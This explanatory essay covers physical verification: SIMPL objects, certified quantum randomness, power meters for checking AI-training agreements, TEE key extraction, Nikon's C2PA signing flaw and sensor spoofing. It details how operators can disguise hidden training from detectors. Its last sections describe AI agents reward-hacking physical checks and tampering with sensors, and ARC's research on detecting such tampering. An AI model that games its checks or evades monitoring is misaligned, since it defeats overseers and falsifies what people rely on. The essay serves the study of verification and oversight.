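One of Rührmair's candidates is a large memory chip whose cells behave differently at different voltages. Simulating a long series of reads and writes, each depending on the last, should take somewhat longer than running it on the chip. He thinks this would work against forgers with limited budgets, but leaves open whether it would stop someone who could manufacture a custom chip. Another candidate is a grid of analogue circuits that all influence each other at once, which a digital computer can only imitate step by step.

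A third design is an optical PUF that is simple enough to simulate. The challenge determines which small lasers in an array are on, and the brightness at each sensor depends on a sum with one term for each laser. With 10,000 lasers and 10,000 sensors, a simulation needs about 100 million multiplications and as many additions. In the device itself, the light produces the same result in nanoseconds. Rührmair expected the difference in time to be small but probably detectable.

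That expectation no longer holds, because the calculation multiplies a large table of numbers by a list, which is what AI chips do best. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could in principle do the arithmetic in 0.2 microseconds, although fetching the numbers from memory takes longer. The real object's speed also depends on its sensors, which have to deliver 10,000 readings before the next step of a chain can begin. If that takes longer than the calculation, the chip is faster than the object.

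Rührmair's prototype data showed that software could predict the responses of a real optical system. The prototype was not built for speed, so it did not test the more important claim, that such simulation is too slow. Rührmair wrote that the search for a secure, practical and cheap SIMPL system was not settled.

A better design would use responses that are hard to calculate but easy to check, like the solution to a sudoku. Rührmair suggests physical systems governed by differential equations, where substituting a proposed solution into the equations takes much less work than finding one. The verifier would then not need to run the slow simulation, so the gap could be much larger.

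### Random numbers from a quantum processor

A quantum computer gives a much larger gap than these objects do, at least for certain tasks. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues used one to produce random numbers for a client who didn't trust the machine's operator. Without a check, a dishonest operator could send numbers prepared the day before, which would look just as random.

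The client sent randomly chosen quantum programs, called circuits, over the internet to a processor with 56 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Each circuit makes some outputs more likely than others. A quantum processor running the circuit tends to produce the likely ones, while an ordinary computer has to simulate the circuit to identify them. The client therefore set a deadline and later checked whether most of the outputs were likely ones.

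The processor took about 2.2 seconds per circuit on average. The researchers estimated that the best known simulation would take about 100 seconds using all of Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Checking an output took just as much computation, so they verified only 1,522 of the 30,010 outputs, using several supercomputers. Those outputs scored 0.32, on a scale where random guesses average 0 and a perfect quantum processor averages 1.

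This low score makes forgery easier, because a partial simulation scores roughly in proportion to the work put into it. To reach 0.32 on every circuit in time, a forger would need about 15 times Frontier's computing power (0.32 × 100 / 2.2), instead of the about 45 times needed to imitate a perfect processor. That is still a large barrier in 2026, but a government or a very large technology company could conceivably overcome it.

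The researchers certified 71,313 bits of randomness, assuming that the forger has limited computing power and can't predict the circuits, and that no simulation method is much better than the best known one. Their analysis also covers only a restricted class of realistic attackers, not every attack that physics allows. If the assumptions hold, the client knows that somebody ran a quantum process after receiving the circuits. The result doesn't show where the processor was or what else its operator was doing.

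### Gaps that depend on the best algorithm

The assumption about simulation methods is especially suspect. When Google announced in 2019 that its Sycamore processor had outperformed ordinary computers, it estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task. Pan, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, did an equivalent calculation in about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips, mainly by using a better algorithm.

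AI systems now find such algorithms too. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Many researchers had relied on this hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve.

None of the schemes in this section relied on the refuted claim, so the refutation doesn't make them easier to forge. Distance bounding relies on the speed of light and ordinary cryptography, SIMPL systems on the speed of particular objects, and the quantum experiment on the difficulty of simulating random circuits. The refutation also concerns how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger, whereas a SIMPL system with a twofold lead over simulation fails once anyone can simulate that one object twice as fast.

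## Power and other measurements of computing hardware

Someone who finds a faster way to simulate an object can beat a response deadline, but the chips that run the simulation still use electricity, and an outside meter can record it. This matters for proposed agreements to limit AI training, which would need a way to check what data centres are doing without trusting their owners. Here the prover is the data centre's operator, and the verifier is an inspector who owns the meter. Meter readings can put a fairly firm upper limit on how much computing a known site did, but they are much weaker evidence of which program it ran.

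### Why computing leaves traces

A chip computes by switching transistors. Each switch moves a little electric charge, which takes energy, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. The chip also has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange data with other chips, and every step takes time. An inspector can therefore measure electricity, heat, network traffic and hours of use from outside the chip.

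Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe power draw as

P = r·F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as idling and cooling. If r and P₀ never changed, a power meter would work as a counter of operations. But r depends on the chip's voltage, the precision of the numbers, their actual values and how far they travel inside the chip. The operator controls all four, and a power meter shows none of them.

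### How much a megawatt can compute

A site that draws one megawatt, or a million joules per second, uses about 2.6 × 10¹² joules in 30 days. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a maximum power of 700 watts, or about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. (The data sheet lists twice that speed because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.) If all the electricity went to H100s running at their rated efficiency, the site could do at most about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in that time.

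Newer chips raise this cap, and so does lower precision, which means storing each number in fewer bits. The table uses Nvidia's ratings.

| Chip | Precision | Operations per joule | Cap for 1 megawatt over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 0.78 × 10¹² | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| A100 | 8-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| H100 | 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |
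| B200 | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹² | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| B200 | 4-bit | 9.0 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A one-megawatt site full of H100s running at 16-bit precision would need at least 27 months to perform that many operations. With B200s at 4-bit precision, it could take a little over four months. The verifier therefore has to know which chips are on the site or assume the most efficient ones available.

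Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, so it would be risky to assume that a suspected training run uses 16-bit numbers.

Chips can exceed even their rated efficiency. Kimpson and colleagues measured 16-bit operations on an A100 and found that each took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The rating implies 1.28 picojoules, so the least energy-intensive operations used about 14% less. A careful verifier would assume a figure somewhat below the lowest measurement, since an operator might save more energy by lowering the voltage. The cap comes from present engineering and not from a law of nature, because an H100 operation uses roughly 250 million times the thermodynamic minimum for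 erasing a bit.

With a suitable margin, the claim that the site did not exceed the cap is still strong, because the operator can't get around it by disguising the work. The real total is usually well below the cap because cooling takes part of the electricity and chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

### How much can hide beside declared work

A harder problem arises when the operator declares a permitted job and the verifier wants to know whether the chips did anything else. An honest job might use expensive operations, so the verifier has to allow for that much energy. A cheater can run the same job with cheap operations and spend the difference on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues express this limit as

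hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low)·D + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

where D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each could take, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the energy for everything else, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared job leaves free.

For example, suppose the declared job uses 42% of an A100's 16-bit capacity. The cheapest hidden operation that the researchers measured, at 8-bit precision, took 0.51 picojoules. The uncertainty in idle power was 41.2 watts, enough for hidden work equal to 0.26 of the chip's capacity. The energy limit is then

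0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The chip is free for the other 58% of the time and can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the available time also limits hidden work to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the most the chip could have done at 16-bit precision over the whole period. The meter therefore can't rule out that much hidden work.

That figure is pessimistic because it assumes a cheater can minimize the energy used by the declared job, the idling and the hidden work all at once. When the researchers tried to hide work without raising the total energy, they managed 0.41, which is still a lot to miss.

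The verifier can lower the limit to 0.34 by rerunning the declared job to measure its energy use, but only if the verifier also knows how fast the operator's chip was running, which no deployable method can yet establish. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1. Assuming that the hidden work resembles a real language model, rather than multiplications by zero, reduces the limit to 0.071. A further assumption about idle power gives 0.059, a best case that depends on all the other assumptions. The measurements came from the A100's own energy counter, and an outside meter would add uncertainty.

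### How the six-layer proposal would use these measurements

The most detailed plan for combining such measurements is Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It proposes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers want each layer to verify compliance by itself, so that a cheater would have to defeat all six. They based the plan on published work and 18 expert interviews, not on new experiments.

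Power meters can't confirm that a declared job happened, so the plan adds reruns on computers that the verifier trusts. During training, the operator saves snapshots of the model. The verifier picks neighbouring snapshots at random, repeats the training between them and checks that the results roughly match. A dishonest operator might submit code that only loads results prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues propose defences such as a random starting point and a random order for the training data, but they say that these have had only limited testing and that new attacks are possible.

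Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and the verifier would compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should produce. The most complete taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs the key.

The power meters would then help show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing at the site. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each with its own assumptions.

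| What the verifier compares | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|
| Hours the chips were active, and hours the declared jobs needed | The highest share of their rated speed that the chips could have reached |
| Operations estimated from energy, and operations declared | How many operations a joule buys, and how many of them were repeats |
| The pattern of power over time, and the pattern expected from the declared jobs | What the honest pattern looks like, and that nobody has squeezed the same pattern into fewer hours of work |

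(Repeats occur because a chip often recalculates a result instead of fetching it from memory.)

The assumed chip speed makes a big difference. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the operator declares a job of 10²⁴ 16-bit operations and the reruns confirm it. If the chips ran at 50% of their rated speed, the job took about 562,000 chip-hours, and 22% of the site's time is unexplained. If they ran at only 40%, it took about 702,000 chip-hours, and only 2.5% is unexplained. Baker and colleagues would assume a high speed, so that a cheater can't hide work by running chips more efficiently than expected. An honest but inefficient operator would then look suspicious, and they suggest helping such operators become more efficient.

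All three methods also assume that nobody has tampered with the meters and that the verifier knows about every site. Precise results might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. The researchers think external measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction. They warn that the technical layers will "likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" in research and infrastructure.

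### Telling training from inference

Many proposed rules would restrict training but allow inference, which means running a finished model. During training, the computer also calculates how to improve the model's internal numbers, called weights, and then updates them. These extra steps change the pattern of power use, and four studies from 2026 tested whether a verifier can recognise the difference.

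Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves every second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an outside probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Both pairs used examples to teach software to recognise AI training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe and chip but looked for anything that differed from the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

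| Method | Hardware and data | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips' own readings | 9 Nvidia models, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy (all runs) | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Probe, learning from examples | One H200, 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |
| Probe, comparing with declared work | One H200, 23.4 hours | 100% detected | At least 99.9% detected |
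| Whole-site meter | Simulated | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute periods detected in the hardest case |

The operator's software can falsify the chips' own readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings. In their hardest tests, an evader with a copy of the detector adapted to it and hid up to 94% of the training. After retraining on those disguises, the detector caught all of them, but only 43% to 87% of new disguises of the same kind. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6% detected, partly because the chips have to exchange so much data.

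Rahman and Tajdari argue that a verifier can always detect training from energy use, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. This works only if the verifier knows how much text the chips processed. Otherwise, an operator could train a model and claim to have run inference on three times as much text.

The detector also wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. At that rate, if 1 period in 100 contained hidden training, about three quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

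In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the weights. The disguise that worked best against their detector updated only a small set of weights and mixed training with inference. Adding a rule based on the dip raised detection to at least 98%. But they designed this rule for that disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new one.

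Kimpson's method avoids this problem because it needs no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the verifier must first record the declared work on the operator's own chip. Adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the best-hidden training completely. The monitor still recognised ordinary training almost every time and raised no extra false alarms, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. The verifier must therefore ensure that nobody trains a model during the recording.

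An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing sets it off almost continuously, and so does a training run that discards all its updates. Kimpson also used only one small model, with 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial site would have to record every kind of work it does.

A meter for a whole site would be easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues' software can track this rhythm even when the rhythm drifts. The software needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is far more detail than ordinary electricity billing requires.

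The software gives a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods at an honest site, or about three times a day. The researchers therefore combined each day's results, which lowered the false alarm rate to about 0.1% per day and still caught 87% of runs with the best disguise. These figures may not hold at a real site. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real power data.

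### Hidden hardware, efficiency gains and imitation

The most serious objection is that meters can only measure data centres that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, and looking for secret sites using satellite images, suppliers' records, inspections and whistleblowers. Timing a chip's replies could also help locate it. The researchers admit that chips already in use would be hard to trace. At a known site, the operator might draw unmetered power from a hidden cable or generator, but inspectors could look for these and compare the meter readings with the heat that the cooling system removes.

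Efficiency gains weaken the energy cap in two ways. New chips do more operations per joule, which the verifier can account for by testing the chips. Better training methods are harder to account for because they produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a limit on operations no longer limits what the model can do. Baker and colleagues partly accept this and expect external measurements to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, before a small amount of undeclared computing becomes dangerous.

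The main published response to the problem of imitation is that disguising training takes extra time and computation. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise against the whole-site meter needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model, though the researchers measured this on a model with only 30 million parameters. These burdens might deter a company, but a government that badly wanted to cheat could probably accept them. AI systems that are good at writing efficient code may also find disguises that need less extra time and computation.

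Energy storage could hide the rhythm without slowing the training, by smoothing the power the site draws through its meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, because the storage has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. If the storage is inside the server racks, inspectors also need access to the racks.

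## Signed records of what a machine did in the physical world

An outside meter on a data centre is useful only if its readings reach the inspector unchanged. Engineers usually protect such data with a digital signature. The meter holds a secret private key, and anyone may have the matching public key. The meter computes a hash of the data, a short string that changes completely if a single character of the data changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data.

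Nobody has published a practical way to forge the standard signatures without the key, or proved that doing so is impossible. A forger will usually find it easier to interfere with what happens before the signing.

### From the doorstep to the complaints desk

Suppose a robot delivers a parcel and the customer later says it never came. The courier company produces a signed record containing a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep, the time, and the robot's position. Six links connect the delivery to the person who reads this record.

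| Link | What happens | What the signature protects |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The robot puts the parcel on a step | Nothing. The box may be empty or the house may be the wrong one |
| Sensor | The camera and the satellite receiver turn light and radio waves into numbers | Nothing. The robot signs false numbers as readily as true ones |
| Processor | Software compresses the picture and adds the time and position | Nothing, unless the verifier can also check which software ran |
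| Signature | A chip signs the file | It ties the file to one key, as long as nobody has stolen the key or tricked the chip into signing something else |
| Storage | The file sits on the company's server | It reveals any later change to the file, but not that someone deleted other files |
| Reader | An employee or a program checks the file | It lets the reader detect changes, if the reader also checks that the key is still valid |

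The signature is most useful for the last three links, where the record is already a file. Engineers have tried to extend the protection to earlier links, first to the software and then to the sensor.

### Checking software from a distance

Remote attestation lets a verifier find out which software a distant device has loaded. It works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number.
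2. The device measures its software by computing a hash of the program it has loaded.
3. It signs the hash and the random number together, using a protected key that the program can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hash with that of the approved program.

Without the random number, a device that had since loaded different software could simply send an old attestation again.

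Many servers produce signed records with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor. A customer who rents a server can use a TEE to hide data from the cloud company. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE can also produce a signed statement that it ran the customer's code.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the chipmaker AMD's version of a TEE, lists what the customer still has to trust, including AMD, standard cryptography, and whoever physically hosts the machine. The list doesn't include cloud employees with full control of the server's management software. An AI agent with administrator access to a robot's computer would be in much the same position as those employees, so in principle a TEE could protect records from the agent too.

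Attestation proves only which code the machine loaded, and that code may be wrong. If the approved delivery software records a delivery whenever the gripper opens, the attestation is valid even if the parcel fell into a hedge.

### Keys taken from protected processors

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks on TEEs, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which both require physical access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail, developed at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The researchers could also use stolen attestation keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The Intel machines had the latest security updates and counted as fully trusted at the time. Schneier reports that the attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, though the attacker must also have taken over the operating system.

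Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement about software that never ran, and the statement will pass all the verifier's checks. Researchers demonstrated this by running AI workloads outside the protected area while passing Nvidia's attestation.

*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that these results confirm the decision to exclude physical attacks from what TEEs are supposed to stop. That describes the product fairly, but it gives a verifier little assurance when the prover owns the machine and so has physical access to it.

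The weakness, which was still there in 2026, lies in how the processor encrypts its memory, so repairing it properly requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for such a repair "not realistic as of 2026". Until new hardware is available, the best protection is to keep attackers away from the machine, as a guarded data centre does.

Ordinary attestation doesn't show whether the machine is in such a place. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who had warned about this in 2024, says Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement from the operator for Intel's or AMD's TEEs. *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an endorsement from the organisation responsible for the machine. The Proof of Cloud project relies on witnesses instead.

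Neither would help the parcel robot much. The attacks were on server processors, so they don't show that the chips in robots are equally weak. But strangers could get physical access to a delivery robot in the street during the day, and so could the company, which is the prover in this dispute and keeps the robot in its garage at night.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

Some cameras sign each picture as they take it. Most of them follow C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), an open standard for recording a picture's origin and edits. According to Nikon's manual, its cameras can record the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer. The camera first needs a certificate, a signed statement from a trusted body that a particular public key belongs to that camera.

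Cropping or compressing a picture changes the data, so the camera's original signature no longer matches. Under C2PA, editing software can add its own record of what it did, but the reader then has to trust that software as well. *PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) describes an alternative in which each edited picture carries a short mathematical proof that it came from a signed original through only permitted changes, such as rotation or cropping. The proof reveals nothing about the cropped-out parts. Naveh and Tromer built a working prototype, but the proof can't show that the original was honest.

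A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. To detect this, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses 3D information to verify that the camera photographed a real object and not a flat display. A staged scene would pass this physical check because it is also three-dimensional. In December 2026 the service covered only still images, so it can't be used for the warehouse agent's video.

Canon (2026) began introducing a system for news organisations in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It works with two camera models and adds trusted timestamps. For such a timestamp, an outside service typically signs the file's hash together with the current time. This proves the file existed by then, but the picture could be older. It mainly stops someone from creating a picture today and claiming it dates from last year.

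### How Nikon lost its certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign pictures under C2PA. The service was meant mainly for news organisations and other users who needed especially trustworthy pictures. Nikon confirmed a fault eight days later and then suspended the service.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that the camera would sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature was perfectly valid. (A test for the camera's noise fingerprint might have caught this fake.)

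Nikon announced in September that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, as Digital Camera World also reported in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Photographers who had used the service honestly lost their proof too. Nikon told them the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Even this did not fully solve the problem, because cameras that already had a certificate could go on signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Readers were also likely to accept the signatures, because the available checking tools did not look for withdrawn certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his fakes failed. Nikon did not control those tools. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a final fix would probably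 also need new camera software.

The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). It had worked for about a week and then been disabled for almost a year.

These fakes did not require breaking the cryptography or stealing a key, because a forger can get a genuine camera to sign the wrong data.

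### Signing inside the sensor

In a phone or robot, a sensor reading normally passes through the operating system before it is signed, so anyone who controls the operating system can change the reading. In *Trusted Sensors for Participatory Sensing and IoT Applications*, Haider, Höberl and Rinner move the signing into the sensor's controller chip. The signing key comes from a weak physically unclonable function (PUF), such as the chip's memory cells.

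Because the PUF's response varies slightly, the device needs an error-correcting code to recover the same key each time. In one standard method, the device picks a random code word C during manufacture and stores

W = r ⊕ C

where r is the PUF's response and ⊕ means flipping each bit of r where C has a 1. W doesn't have to be secret. Later, the PUF gives a slightly different response r′, and the device computes r′ ⊕ W. The result is C with a few bits wrong. The device corrects these bits, calculates r = C ⊕ W, and hashes r to get the key.

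Suppose the only code words are 000 and 111, the original response is 101, and the device picks 111. Then W = 101 ⊕ 111 = 010. If the PUF later returns 100, the device computes 100 ⊕ 010 = 110 and corrects it to 111 because most of the bits are ones. It then recovers the original response, 111 ⊕ 010 = 101. Someone who reads W learns that the response was either 101 or 010, but not which.

This code can correct only one error. If each bit is wrong 5% of the time, two or more of the three bits will be wrong about once in 138 attempts. Haider and colleagues want at most one failure in a million, which requires a longer code.

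The key from the PUF also protects the controller's software. Each time the sensor starts, code that nobody can change after manufacture checks the next program before running it. The researchers built a prototype camera, and their preliminary results suggest that these protections use little of its computing capacity.

This design suits an AI agent that runs on the robot's main computer. The agent could still withhold pictures or choose where to point the camera, but it couldn't alter a picture without invalidating the signature. Haider and colleagues also mention a proposal by Rosenfeld and colleagues for a PUF whose response depends on both the verifier's challenge and the sensor's reading. This PUF resembles the witness objects in temperature proofs, and it would leave no separate reading for a forger to replace before it is signed.

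### Fooling a sensor through physics

A sensor that signs its readings immediately can still sign a false one. A thermometer's software calculates the temperature from a voltage, and things other than heat can produce that voltage.

In 2017, researchers showed that sounds in a YouTube video, played through a phone's own speaker, could control the readings of the phone's motion sensor. Others used ultrasound, which people can't hear, to give commands to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Interference has also made a Tesla's sensors miss obstacles and report ones that weren't there. In another demonstration, electromagnetic waves made a thermometer show −1,409 °F, which is below absolute zero.

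Cryptography can't prevent this, because the false signal enters before there are any data to protect. Software can reject a temperature below absolute zero, but a careful forger would choose a believable one.

Manufacturers can make such interference harder by changing how they mount a sensor or design its circuits. They could also give software access to more of the sensor's internal diagnostic data, which might reveal a suspicious signal. In factories, engineers can compare readings with a model's predictions. All such tests can wrongly reject readings. In 2017, the US weather agency NOAA found that its software had been throwing out genuine readings from a station in northern Alaska, where the climate had warmed so fast that the data looked faulty.

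Another defence is to use several sensors that work on different physical principles. Two motion sensors of the same model may both respond to the same sound, but a scale probably won't. The parcel robot could compare its camera footage with the reading from a scale under the cargo bay, which should drop by the parcel's weight.

### When several sensors make the same mistake

Suppose a robot has three sensors, and each wrongly confirms 5% of failed deliveries. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly confirm the same delivery with a probability of

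0.05³ = 0.000125

or once in 8,000 failed deliveries.

Now suppose that 1% of failed deliveries have a cause that misleads every sensor, such as a wrong address in the robot's instructions. The camera sees a doorstep, the scale registers that the parcel has gone, and the satellite receiver confirms the address that the robot was given. Let c be the probability of such a shared cause and q the chance that a sensor errs when there isn't one. For n sensors,

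P(all wrong) = c + (1 − c)·qⁿ

To keep each sensor's total error rate at 5%, q has to be about 4%. The results are very different from those for independent errors:

| Sensors | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

With the shared cause, three sensors fail together about 80 times as often as in the simple calculation. Adding sensors cannot bring the rate below 1%.

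Shared errors are a bigger problem with an intelligent forger, which can cause them deliberately. If all three readings pass through a computer that the AI agent controls, the agent can falsify them together whenever it likes. Putting a separate key inside each sensor would remove that shared cause, but it wouldn't help with the wrong address, since all three readings would be true.

### A finished command and a delivered parcel

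*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) distinguishes finishing a command from achieving its purpose. It separates four questions about each action: whether the system accepted the request, whether the execution ended, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the result is what the user wanted. In its example, a robot's grasping program reports success, but the robot's wrist camera shows that the cup is still on the shelf.

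When a robot delivers a parcel, its software can easily record that it accepted the command to let go and that the gripper opened. Signing this log would make it a reliable record of the commands, but would not show that the parcel is on the step or that the step belongs to the customer. The parcel's location can also change, since a parcel that was on the step at noon may be gone by one o'clock.

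*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a design in which the same system plans the actions and judges whether they succeeded. This helps catch honest mistakes, such as the missed cup, but gives little protection against a dishonest agent. The proposed evaluation framework does call for independent checks of the outcome.

Even genuine measurements from laboratory robots need interpretation. The A-Lab team reported that its automated laboratory had made dozens of inorganic compounds. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) notes that critics later questioned how the compounds had been identified. Signed instrument data would not have settled that dispute, which was about what the measurements meant. Asking another AI may not settle such disputes either. The paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reports that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed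 ones, although that model is now old.

Ding and colleagues also examined 24 automated research systems, most of which work only on computers. They found that 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had publicly released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems were described as running the whole research cycle by themselves. Only one of these checked its results against an outside measurement during the cycle, and it predated agents based on language models.

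AI agents are getting easier access to equipment. Zhu and Cai describe the Model Hardware Standard, a proposed common way for agents to find and operate many kinds of programmable devices. Anthropic previewed it in August 2026. Zhu and Cai sensibly treat such announcements only as evidence that an interface exists, not that it works reliably.

Few deployed or tested systems attest a physical action. Cloud processors attest their software, and signing cameras attest pictures. A prototype PUF-based camera by Haider and colleagues attests a sensor's data. The radio-wave experiment by Tobisch and colleagues came closer by showing that nobody had moved the drums in a sealed container, but it needed a specially prepared room. None of these systems could attest that a robot delivered a parcel to the right person.

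Evidence from someone else may be more practical. Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that agents need an independent channel for checking results, such as confirmation that a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. They also warn against confusing consistency with correctness, because a system can consistently return the same wrong answer. Rereading a robot's log therefore adds no evidence that the log is accurate.

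For a parcel, the recipient is the obvious independent source. In the DoorDash case, the recipient's own photograph was enough to expose the fake. But a recipient who wants a refund also has a reason to lie, so the courier company can't rely on their word alone.

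## Using physical checks to oversee and train AI systems

An AI developer could train a delivery agent by running, thousands of times a day, the same physical check that a courier company might run once to settle a complaint. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score comes from a physical check, training reinforces any behaviour that passes the check, whether or not the parcel arrived.

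### How training spreads a rare trick

An error rate measured before training can be badly wrong afterwards. In an invented example, deliveries are difficult and honest attempts pass the check 50% of the time. Before training, one attempt in 1,000 happens to use a trick that passes 95% of the time without a delivery. Only about 1 pass in 500 is false, which might seem acceptable.

Now suppose that each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passes. After n rounds, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts is

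starting ratio × (pass rate of the trick / pass rate of honest work)ⁿ

Here the ratio of attempts that use the trick to those that don't grows by a factor of 1.9 per round. The trick makes up 38% of attempts after 10 rounds and 94% after 15. Real training is messier, but it also pushes toward such tricks. The simulated robot that learned to hold its gripper in front of the camera is a small example.

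Making the trick rarer doesn't help much. If only one attempt in a million used it at first, it would take over half of the attempts after 22 rounds instead of 11. (Training can't reward a trick that the agent never tries, but a capable agent may work one out by reasoning.)

Making the trick less reliable helps far more. If better sensors cut its pass rate to 40%, below the honest rate, it becomes rarer with every round. But the result also depends on the task. On harder deliveries, where honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts would double every round.

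### Sensor tampering as an alignment problem

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, considers this one of the clearest problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano describes an AI system that predicts what the sensors will show after each possible action and searches for one with good predicted readings. Some of those readings would come from good outcomes and others from corrupted sensors. If corrupting the sensors is easier, the system may well choose an action that does so. This can happen even if the system was never trained on the check, because the search itself selects for good readings.

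Christiano warns that if developers fix each flaw as they find it, they may produce systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly and catastrophically take power from humanity. Presumably this is because the fixes remove only the kinds of tampering that people can notice.

ARC would rather look for tampering inside the AI system, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. The predicted readings are normally consistent because the sensors all reflect the same real scene, but after tampering they are consistent because someone designed the fake to look coherent. Software might be able to detect this difference in the system's internal calculations even if the readings are identical. Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that such different mechanisms can always be told apart, in a sense precise enough to prove and strong enough to rule out tampering.

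### Why a reliable test can fail under selection

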